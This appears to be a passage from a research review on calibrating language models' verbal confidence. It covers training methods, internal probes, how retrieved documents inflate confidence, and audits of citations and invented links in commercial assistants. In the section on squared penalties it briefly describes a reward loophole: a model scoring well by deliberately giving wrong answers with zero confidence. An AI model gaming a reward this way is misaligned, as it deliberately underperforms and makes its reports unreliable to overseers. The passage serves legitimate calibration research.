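A model's confidence should change if its answer changes. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested whether this happens in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model several different answers to the same question, up to 30 for trivia questions, and recorded the probability it assigned to each confidence rating. They then compared these distributions for every pair of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and about 0.69 if they don't overlap. Most values were close to zero, meaning the models' confidence barely changed with the answer. They also replaced the answer with meaningless padding, and the untrained models still gave mostly high ratings.

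A model like this might still be less confident on hard questions than on easy ones, but it could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. These two models could do neither, since their AUROCs on three sets of questions were between 0.50 and 0.56.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, got a different result with a larger model, Gemma 3 27B. When they replaced the model's representation of a high-confidence answer with an average from other questions, the stated confidence fell to the lowest rating. Further tests showed that the model gathers information from the answer at the line break just after it, stores that information there, and retrieves it when writing its confidence. Copying the stored state from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer had not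 changed. Token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the stored state explained another 38%.

Both results may be right for the models tested. Gemma 3 27B's confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, so it must have reflected something about the answers or the questions, while the two smaller models' confidence reflected almost nothing about either. Answer-independence is therefore a fault of only some models.

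### The same answer from the model and from a user

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, kept the answer the same and changed who appeared to have given it. They showed six open models a multiple-choice question and put an answer in either the model's own earlier message or the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was in that answer. They did this for each of the four options.

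The models were more confident in answers labelled as their own. The average difference was 18 points when they stated a percentage and 27 points when they chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 and 22 points. A tendency to agree with users would have had the opposite effect.

Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Their average total was 198% to 315% for answers labelled as the model's own and 135% to 243% for answers labelled as the user's, depending on how the researchers asked. This fits the findings of Seo and colleagues, because a model whose confidence depends little on what an answer says will give high confidence to contradictory answers. Labelling the answers as the model's own then raises all four confidences. Similarly, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) concludes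 that stated confidence reflects a model's commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is right.

An easy remedy is to present the model's answer as if the user had written it. When confidence was stated as a percentage, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.18. But three quarters of the answers in this test were wrong, so almost anything that reduced confidence would have improved calibration. The remedy also lowered the ECE by 0.15 on a version of the questions without answer options. It may do less to help rank right answers above wrong ones, since both lost confidence in broadly similar ways.

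Training models to follow instructions adds more to their overconfidence than the chat format does. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared each model with its base version, which had not had this training. Instruction training raised the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.06 to 0.19, and adding the chat format raised it to 0.22. For stated percentages, the ECE was already high in the base models, at 0.39. It rose to 0.55 with instruction training and to 0.61 with the chat format added.

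### Separate internal signals for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for information about accuracy inside models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used *probes*, simple formulas that predict something from a model's internal numbers. One probe predicted how often Qwen2.5-7B would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it would state. Both worked fairly well on new questions.

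Each probe's prediction rises along one direction in the space of the model's internal numbers. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For these probes it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs but does not use it when it states its confidence.

They then pushed the model's internal state along the confidence direction, choosing the size of the push for each question to make the stated confidence match the accuracy probe's prediction. On mathematics problems, this lowered the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B.

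This is good evidence that the model's internal state can predict its accuracy, but weaker evidence that the model has an estimate of its own accuracy. The probe learned from marked answers, so it may only have learned which kinds of problem the model tends to get wrong. The right angle also doesn't show that the two signals conflict, since unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles. The models also stated their confidence without solving the problem, so the experiment did not test confidence in a finished answer.

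Miao and Ungar also report that the two directions became opposed when one prompt asked for both a confidence estimate and a solution. They attribute this to the reasoning distorting the confidence. But the prompt asked for the confidence first, and they measured the model's internal state before it had written anything, so the cause must be the prompt rather than the reasoning.

The gap between internal and stated confidence can be much smaller. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in a forecasting model, using a probe to measure internal confidence. The probe and the stated confidence ranked forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% came true only 70% of the time.

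### When a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

A model can also go wrong earlier, by answering when it should decline. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how this happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains. When it recognises a name, internal features for known people and things suppress that default. If the name is unfamiliar, the default stays on and the model replies that it doesn't know.

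The fault occurs when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact it was asked for. Sify's *AI hallucinations are a lie, here's what really happens inside ChatGPT* describes a researcher asking Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the default, but the model could not recall a paper he had written, so it produced a plausible one.

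To check that these features cause the behaviour, the researchers activated them for Michael Batkin, a made-up person, and suppressed Claude's default of declining to answer. Claude then invented facts about him. The study doesn't show how many hallucinations start this way, but the mechanism may help explain why, in the studies of training text, common names were only a weak sign of a correct answer.

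Reporting the internal signal more accurately would not fix this fault, because the signal itself is wrong. It indicates whether the model knows the person rather than whether it knows the paper.

### Why a squared penalty rewards honest confidence

Several training methods use the Brier score as a penalty. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is correct and q² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

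p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, so the expected penalty is smallest when q = p. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, rather than its square, it would reward exaggeration. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, the expected penalty would be 0.7 − 0.4q, which is smallest when the model claims 100% confidence.

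*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to confidence that a model writes as text. Before writing its confidence, the model assigns a probability to every number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner calculates the Brier penalty for each number, averages the penalties weighted by those probabilities, and adjusts the model to reduce the average. The model does best by putting all its probability on the number closest to p. Training doesn't require knowing p, only whether each answer was right or wrong.

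In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its outputs, the Brier score used alone has the same loophole as calibration error, since a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a point for a correct answer, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The expected reward becomes

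p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

An honest report earns p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. At p = 0.7, reporting 70% confidence earns 0.49, while reporting 100% earns 0.40. The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but it would not work here because its penalties have no upper limit. A model would score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

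Any single answer is either right or wrong, so p is the share of correct answers among those the model can't tell apart. If it couldn't tell any of them apart, it would do best to state its average accuracy every time. The reward encourages a model to use any information it has about whether an answer is correct, but can't guarantee that it has any.

### What training changed

Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. Seo and colleagues' method, also called ADVICE, uses pairs of right and wrong answers to the same trivia question to train the model to give high confidence to the right answer and low confidence to the wrong one. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason, answer, discuss its uncertainty and then state a confidence, using HotpotQA in one run and mathematics in another.

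The table gives scores before and after training. The unseen tasks differ between studies, so the methods are not directly comparable.

| Method and model | ECE, trained task | ECE, unseen tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfTuner, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| ConfTuner, Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.65 |
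| ADVICE, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 → 0.10 | 0.40 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 0.64 |
| ADVICE, Mistral-7B | 0.33 → 0.15 | 0.44 → 0.32 | 0.52 → 0.61 |
| ADVICE, Gemma-2-9B | 0.22 → 0.06 | 0.30 → 0.09 | 0.51 → 0.62 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B (HotpotQA) | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B (mathematics) | 0.39 → 0.10 | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.60 |

Calibration improved in every case, but usually less on unseen tasks. Ranking also improved, but AUROC on unseen tasks never exceeded 0.68, so confidence remained a weak guide to which answers were wrong.

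In the HotpotQA run, ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, raised the ECE on unseen tasks from 0.40 to 0.46. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was about the same as RLCR's (63.0% compared with 62.1%). These results support the argument that right-or-wrong grading encourages overconfidence, and show that changing the reward can help. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to discuss its uncertainty helped much less, lowering its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

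On two unseen sets of questions, ADVICE had a lower ECE than ConfTuner in five of six cases, while ConfTuner had a higher AUROC in four of six. After ADVICE training, hiding the answer lowered the models' confidence, as intended. This doesn't prove that ignoring the answer was the main cause of overconfidence, because the training also taught the models which answers were wrong.

A later test, however, found that RLCR improved calibration but barely changed how well confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained models on mathematics and tested them on six unseen tasks. RLCR lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE from 0.49 to 0.20 but left its AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.54. For Qwen3-8B, the ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.22 and the AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.66. RLCR could also lower accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 52.1% of the mathematics problems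 right with RLCR and 59.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Lee and Lee's own method also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning. It recovered more than half of the lost accuracy and lowered the ECE further, but the AUROC on unseen tasks was still only 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.69 for Qwen3-8B.

### A preregistered failure and its rescue

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a failed training attempt. Cacioli preregistered the plan, including the result that would end the study. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence the model should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. As planned, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on wrong answers.

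After training, the AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rule, the study should stop. The filter had removed nearly every example of low confidence, so the model learned to state 95% confidence almost every time.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. Training on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets gave 0.501, so the gain came from the targets and not from practice with the format. But the model now stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% almost every time. Answers with 5% confidence were right 22.3% of the time and those with 95% confidence were right 77.1% of the time, so both confidence levels were about 17 to 18 points too extreme. Accuracy fell again, to 49.7%.

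The evidence for the rescue is weaker than the evidence for the failure because Cacioli devised the rescue after seeing the first result and tested it on the same questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark not used in the training, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy there appeared to jump from 54.2% to 77.4%, but this needs replication because the model had also changed how it wrote its answers and Cacioli used a different program to read them.

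### Missing knowledge or poor reporting

The same study allows a rough estimate of how much of the ranking problem came from poor reporting in one small model, Gemma 3 4B. Before training, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while a probe of its internal state reached 0.805. The probe closed 56% of the gap between stated confidence and a perfect AUROC of 1, so by this measure poor reporting accounted for about 56% of the problem. The probe detected no information that would fix the rest.

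That share varies widely. In the forecasting model, the probe ranked answers no better than stated confidence did, but its calibration error was half as large. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, a probe of the ordinarily trained Qwen2.5-7B reached only 0.55 on HotpotQA, so the model held little information that better reporting could recover, at least in a form a simple probe could read.

Information that a probe or further training can recover may not be self-knowledge. Li and colleagues had their trained Llama-3.1-8B judge answers by GPT-4o without access to GPT-4o's internal calculations. The Llama model's confidence had an average AUROC of 0.63 and an ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.59 and 0.164 for GPT-4o's own confidence. Training must therefore partly teach a model which questions and answers are doubtful for any model.

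Inflated confidence is thus mostly a reporting problem, since training on a few thousand marked examples can remove much of it, even on unseen tasks. Poor reporting only partly explains why models fail to pick out their wrong answers. On unfamiliar tasks, missing knowledge seems to be the larger cause. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the balance between the two causes in frontier models is unknown.

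## Experiments that use sources and confidence together

A reader who knows whether an answer has support and how confident the model is can compare the two. There are four possible combinations.

| Sources | Confidence | What this suggests | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | High | The answer is probably right if the source is reliable | Use it, but open the source if a mistake would be costly |
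| Supported | Low | The source may be unclear, or may conflict with another source or with the model's memory | Read the passage and look for a better source |
| Unsupported | Low | The model is probably guessing | Search again, or treat the question as unanswered |
| Unsupported | High | The model may know a fact that the documents lack, or may have made something up | Don't rely on it until an independent source confirms it |

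A program can start a search automatically when the model is unsure, much as QuCo-RAG does when names are rare in the training text. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a model answered trivia questions from memory if its confidence, calculated from token probabilities, was high enough, and retrieved documents if not. It retrieved documents for 58% of the questions and gained 18.75 points of accuracy, compared with 19.75 points when it retrieved them for every question.

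### Confident answers without support

Confident, unsupported answers are the hardest to deal with, because a model can express as much confidence in a fabricated answer as in a correct one. In Alrajeh's test on data-protection law, 91% of the 90 fabricated citations had a stated confidence of at least 0.8, so flagging every response below 0.8 would have caught only about 8 of them.

The subject of the question was a better warning of fabrication. Without documents, the models correctly identified which article of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, covers a given matter at least 94% of the time. For the Saudi law, they were right 7% to 40% of the time, depending on the model. Flagging every response about the Saudi law, roughly half of the total, would have caught 82 of the 90 fabrications.

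Alrajeh recommends looking up every cited article in the official text before showing the answer. This check has to confirm that the article exists and compare what it covers with the answer. On answerable questions about the Saudi law, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one.

Rejecting every unsupported answer would also discard many correct ones. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of documents sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite and plausible answer, whether or not that answer is correct. When the documents were insufficient, leading models of the time answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly. Often they had learned the answer in training, but sometimes they guessed a yes-or-no question correctly or filled in one step missing from the documents.

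### What a second sign adds

Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and that a source check flags 70 of them along with 180 supported claims. Suppose also that the model reports low confidence in 50% of the unsupported claims and 15% of the supported ones. If the two signs are independent within each group, the model reports low confidence in about 35 of the 70 unsupported claims that the source check flagged, and in about 27 of the 180 supported ones.

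| Rule for flagging a claim | Unsupported claims caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the source check | 70 | 180 | 28% |
| Has low confidence | 50 | 135 | 27% |
| Both | 35 | 27 | 56% |
| Either | 85 | 288 | 23% |

Requiring both signs doubles the precision but misses 65 of the 100 unsupported claims. Accepting either misses only 15 but flags 373 claims.

A reviewer can also work through the claims in order of risk, starting with the 62 that fail the source check and have low confidence. The 188 claims that fail the source check but have high confidence come next. Only 19% of these are actually unsupported, but that is 35 claims, the same number of unsupported claims as in the first group. Flagging this second group is worthwhile only if missing an unsupported claim is more than 153/35, or about 4.4, times as bad as a false alarm. For the 123 claims that pass the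 source check but have low confidence, a miss would have to be more than 108/15, or 7.2, times as bad.

In practice, both signs often have the same cause. For example, a true claim about an obscure person may be hard to find in a search and may also make the model unsure. If the signs shared 81 false alarms instead of 27, the precision of requiring both would be only 30%. In the worst case, every claim with low confidence also fails the source check. Requiring both signs then catches 50 unsupported claims with 135 false alarms, which is no more precise than using one sign. Accepting either sign is the same as using the source check alone.

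Signs that come from the same model are especially likely to share errors. In their trivia test, Meyer and colleagues averaged stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers. The AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.973 for DeepSeek Flash and fell from 0.937 to 0.926 for Claude Sonnet 5, but both changes could be due to chance. Sonnet's repeated answers sometimes all contained the original error (two cases out of eight), as DeepSeek's sometimes did, so agreement made the error look more certain.

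A source check is more independent than a model's self-reported confidence because it relies on outside text, but a bad search can distort both. *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) describes a fact-checking system that gives a verdict only if its evidence and confidence scores both reach a threshold. The system raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on claims about Wikipedia topics from 74.5% to 84.7%, though it also includes other improvements. Dixit and Pandey examined 250 of the system's errors and found that the main cause was poor retrieval, especially of passages about the wrong person or thing. The confidence score offers limited protection against this because a formula calculates it partly from the evidence score.

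The two warning signs can also conflict. *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* (2024) reports that models rely more on supplied documents when they express uncertainty, whether or not the documents contain the answer. An unsure model may therefore copy a false statement from a document and pass the source check, while a confident model may answer from memory and fail it. A detector that flags an answer only when the model is unsure and the sources don't support the answer would miss both kinds of error.

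### Token probability when passages are missing

Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, tested whether *perplexity* can detect answers that the retrieved passages don't support. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with retrieved documents.) Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text. For a text of n tokens, it is

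exp(−(1/n) × sum of log p)

where p is the probability of each token. It is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 50%, and 10 if it gives every token 10%. Perplexity is a form of token probability, not self-reported confidence.

The researchers used four open models and two sets of questions. They planted errors by prompting a model to make one unsupported change to an answer, such as a different date, and matched the faithful and altered answers for length. Perplexity distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91, but it may do worse on natural errors. The researchers calculated perplexity without the instruction to make a change, so the planted errors were likely to have low probability. A model's own hallucinations are probable enough for it to generate them without such an instruction.

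The researchers then let the models make their own errors and varied the number of passages. The table shows the two settings where perplexity failed most clearly with one passage. Each row covers 100 answers per model.

| Passages | Gemma-3-4B on HotpotQA: unsupported answers | AUROC | Qwen2.5-14B on SQuAD: unsupported answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 0.285 | 93 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.754 | 43 | 0.757 |
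| 3 | 32 | 0.790 | 43 | 0.759 |
| 4 | 26 | 0.825 | 48 | 0.827 |

When a model was given one passage, its unsupported answers usually had lower perplexity than its supported ones, so high perplexity was a misleading sign of an unsupported answer. If the passage lacked the fact needed to answer the question, the model could supply it from memory and give its answer a high probability. In other cases, the model declined to answer but repeated a name from the question that wasn't in the passage. These replies counted as unsupported even though they did little harm.

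The exact figures are uncertain because the 0.200 depends on only seven supported answers. Even with two to four passages, Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC on HotpotQA was only 0.62 to 0.66. Still, the experiment shows that low perplexity is not evidence of support unless the passages contain enough information to answer the question.

Ansari and Agrahari also tried a combined score that adds the average token probability, the lowest token probability and a measure of how far the answer's meaning is from that of the passages. On the planted errors, it ranked answers better than perplexity in three of the eight tests, worse in four and equally well in one. It was better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.035 compared with 0.072 for perplexity.

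On 875 human-labelled answers from RAGTruth, perplexity averaged only 0.584 and the combined score 0.643. Most of that improvement came from the average token probability, which scored 0.632 alone. The answer's distance from its source passages scored 0.519, barely better than guessing.

### How documents change stated confidence

Self-reported confidence is also unreliable when a search returns poor documents. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which answered questions using three passages from a Wikipedia search and stated their confidence. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and search method.

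To find out why, they gave models a passage with the correct answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also tested the unhelpful passages on their own. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's averages over four sets of questions. The ranges show the effect of moving the correct passage to a different position.

| Passages supplied | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage only | 0.093 | 0.684 |
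| Correct passage and two on the same topic without the answer | 0.139–0.145 | 0.574–0.590 |
| Correct passage and two irrelevant ones | 0.162–0.164 | 0.533–0.564 |
| Correct passage and two contradicting it | 0.445–0.525 | 0.431–0.599 |
| Irrelevant passages only | 0.273 | 0.738 |
| False passages only | 0.777 | 0.416 |

Adding irrelevant passages raised the models' average confidence, and passages on the same topic had a similar effect. Contradictory passages left confidence about the same, even though the models were wrong much more often. In one test, three passages gave three different home planets for a character in *The Simpsons*. Llama-3.1-8B pointed out the conflict, but chose a wrong planet and stated 80% confidence.

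When all the passages were irrelevant, the model's confidence was less well calibrated than when it was given only the correct passage, but it ranked answers slightly better. The model had to rely on memory there, and its confidence probably reflected which answers it knew.

Liu and colleagues then trained the models on about 2,000 examples to ignore irrelevant passages and to fall back on memory when passages conflict or none helps. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE fell from 0.411 to 0.266 and its AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.751, but its accuracy fell by about 5 points. The other three models' AUROC rose less, and they became slightly more accurate. Falling back on memory when passages conflict is debatable, because memory may be less reliable than a document newer than the model's training text.

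Access to search can raise confidence in wrong answers too. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of the small model Qwen2.5-3B on questions that all three got wrong. The table gives each version's average confidence.

| Questions | No search | Search | Search, after training to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
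| HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |

Much of the increase came with the training, so the documents were not the only cause. Training can't fully explain it either, because when Xuan and colleagues tested a version trained to run computer code on mathematics problems, its confidence in wrong answers was 0.87 to 0.89, compared with about 0.97 without the tool. Code gives a definite result that can expose a mistake, whereas a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. Some models may also have learned to be more confident simply because they searched. *SMARTCAL* (2024) reports that a model tended to state 80% confidence whenever it had used search.

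False documents can make wrong answers sound more certain. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) rated the tone of answers by GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite). Wrong answers scored about 1.6 points higher when all three passages given to the model were false than when all three came from Wikipedia. Because the scale stops at 2, wrong answers given with the Wikipedia passages averaged at most about 0.4. Most of them must have been hedged, so the test partly compares false statements with cautious replies.

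Irrelevant documents don't always make models overconfident. In *I Don't Know* (2026), systems built on a GPT model and a Mistral model could reply "I don't know". With wholly irrelevant documents, they were uncertain in 234 of 240 runs. Incomplete documents were riskier. The basic GPT system answered 19 of 30 questions confidently when given them, almost as many as with relevant documents (22).

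These results are compatible with the finding by Liu and colleagues that confidence rose when irrelevant passages accompanied a correct one. A model can easily decline to answer when nothing it retrieved is about the question. Documents that seem to offer an answer are more likely to mislead it, and contradictory documents harm calibration most.

Confidence after a search can still help rank answers, even when it is far too high. *BrowseConf* (2025) tests AI agents on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 30% of the questions right overall, and 53% of those it answered with 90–94% confidence. But answers with confidence below 70% were almost never right, while those above 95% were right more than twice as often as average. Low confidence was therefore a good reason to search again.

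### Testing both signs on the same answers

Few researchers have tested citations and self-reported confidence together. In a similar test, Meyer and colleagues checked DeepSeek Flash's claims about people against Wikipedia. The model's average confidence was 0.919 for the 83 supported claims and 0.830 for the five contradicted ones. Confidence separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.884, but this is a rough estimate because only five claims were contradicted. The model had stated at least 0.90 confidence in one of those five.

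Joren and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They had each model estimate the probability that its answer was correct, and had another model judge whether the documents were sufficient to answer the question. They combined the two signals in a simple formula to decide when the system should abstain. They compared this method with using confidence alone, with both methods answering the same share of questions.

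On HotpotQA, the combination raised Gemma 27B's accuracy by more than 10 points when it answered only the questions it was most likely to get right. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5 points when it answered about 70% of the questions. On Musique, a harder set of questions that require several steps, Gemma gained nothing, and the formula gave the sufficiency judgement no weight. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, so confidence alone may have identified most of the predictable errors. The experiment is good evidence that sources and confidence can complement each other, but it didn't test citations. Documents can be sufficient to answer a question even if the model cites the wrong one or gives an answer that none of them supports.

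A different way to combine the signs is to let confidence count for more when support is weak. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start from the formula

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported)

Suppose an entailment check gives a claim a 30% chance of being supported, and 95% of supported claims are true. If an estimate based on the model's memory gives the claim a 60% chance of being true without support, the overall chance that the claim is true is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6, or about 71%. If the memory-based estimate is only 10%, the overall chance falls to about 36%. For a claim with a 90% chance of being supported, the same change in that estimate lowers the overall chance only from about 92% to 87%.

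Their method, FRANQ, estimates these probabilities from an entailment check, token probabilities and repeated answers, not from self-reported confidence. They scored it on how well it picked out false answers, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On short factual questions, it scored between 0.28 and 0.54 across four models, only 0.01 to 0.02 above the best single measure for each model. The entailment check alone scored much lower, between 0.16 and 0.37.

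The researchers also planted factual errors in half of the passages and, for this test, used the model's memory to judge supported claims as well. The entailment check scored −0.03, slightly worse than guessing, because an answer copied from a false passage is fully supported by it. The probability the model gave the answer without the passages scored 0.41, and FRANQ scored 0.48. The model's own knowledge can therefore reveal errors that a source check would miss when the source is wrong.

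## Audits of search and research assistants in use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose both the questions and the documents. With a commercial assistant, users choose the questions, and the assistant decides whether to search the web, which pages to open and which to cite. Audits collect answers from these assistants and check the answers against their sources.

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (September 2026), Amani, Lee and colleagues audited everyday use by analysing 171,264 conversations donated by 613 people, who had obtained copies of their chat histories under EU data-protection law. The assistants searched the web in 48,703 exchanges, 87% of them in ChatGPT and the rest in Claude, Grok and DeepSeek.

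The researchers split answers into single claims and looked for support in the citation next to each claim, then in the answer's other citations, and finally in pages the search returned but the answer didn't cite. The adjacent citation supported 30% to 46% of claims. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, uncited pages supported another 14% to 53%. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any of these places.

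A model with web search then rated how factual each claim was, from 1 (clearly incorrect) to 5 (fully correct). The table gives the average ratings.

| Where the claim had support | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation next to the claim | 3.47 | 3.92 | 4.40 | 4.17 |
| Another citation in the answer | 3.35 | 3.53 | 4.35 | 4.31 |
| Search result the answer didn't cite | 3.33 | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.16 |
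| Nowhere | 2.84 | 3.31 | 3.40 | 3.92 |

Unsupported claims had the lowest average accuracy rating on every platform, although the difference on Claude could be due to chance. Claims supported only by uncited pages were rated nearly as accurate as cited ones. A missing citation is therefore a much weaker sign of error than missing support, but a reader who sees only the answer can't tell whether an uncited claim has support. A citation doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Even ChatGPT's claims with their own citation averaged between 3 (mixed or uncertain accuracy) and 4 (mostly correct).

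These figures depend heavily on the models that did the judging. The researchers generally used a small model from each assistant's own developer, to avoid sending one company's conversations to another, so ratings for different platforms are not comparable. Three of the researchers also labelled 30 examples by hand, and the judge's verdicts on support matched their majority 93% of the time. But the three agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict (a κ of 0.167, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That κ and their raw agreement of 78% imply that one label made up about 84% of all the labels they gave. A judge that always gave that label would have matched the majority about as often as this one did.

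### Why unsupported claims score lower

The lower ratings don't prove that a lack of support makes claims false. The judge that rated factuality could search the web, so a true claim that is hard to find online was likely to fail the support check and then get a low or uncertain rating. Obscure subjects can also cause both problems. The definition of a claim also included opinions and predictions, which often no page could settle.

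Amani and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect by sending 1,000 of the donated prompts to newer models, with search available and with it switched off. GPT-5.3 used search when answering 140 of them, and its factuality scores on those prompts averaged 3.50 with search and 2.81 without. Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-v4-flash also did better with search, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which used search on 825 prompts, did slightly worse (3.29 with search and 3.41 without). Search seems to make some models' answers more accurate, but the experiment compared whole answers, so it doesn't show how a missing source affects the accuracy of a particular claim.

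### Invented and dead links

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked about 23,000 links that ten systems had given in answers to research questions. To separate invented links from links to pages that had since disappeared, they looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and classed it as invented if the archive had no saved copy. By this test, between 3.0% and 13.3% of links were invented, depending on the system. Amani and colleagues also used the archive and found lower rates, between 1% and 2% on three platforms and 0.3% on Grok.

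Much of the difference may come from how each study defined a failed link. Rao and colleagues counted nearly every error and timeout, except when a site refused access. Amani and colleagues counted only pages that the site reported as missing, and put other errors in a separate category, which made up about 10% of ChatGPT's links. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 links with unclear errors in an ordinary browser, 89% were live or had only blocked automated visits.

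The systems and tasks also differed. Rao and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on demanding research questions, while the donated conversations included everyday requests about travel or shopping. The highest rate of invented links, 13.3%, came from Gemini's deep research mode, which searches many times and writes a long report, with 113 links per question. OpenAI's deep research gave 41 links per question, and only 3.5% of them counted as invented, so long reports don't have to contain many invented links.

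Both definitions can also misclassify a real page as invented if the archive never saved it. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT's search had returned 3,190 of the 3,277 links that Amani and colleagues classed as invented. A page that a search engine returns has probably existed, so most of these links were probably dead, not made up by the model. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds but acknowledge that gaps in the archive push the rates up.

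In a second test, with 168,021 links from three newer models, the share of links that failed for any reason varied by subject, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

Broken links are relatively easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tests links and had them replace any that failed. Before this, 4.9% to 16.0% of links were broken, depending on the model. Afterwards, 0.1% to 0.8% were broken according to the paper's text, or 0.5% to 2.4% according to its table of outcomes. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links. The fix also requires a capable model. The small model GPT-5-nano ran the test but kept proposing links that had failed it.

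### Working links to the wrong evidence

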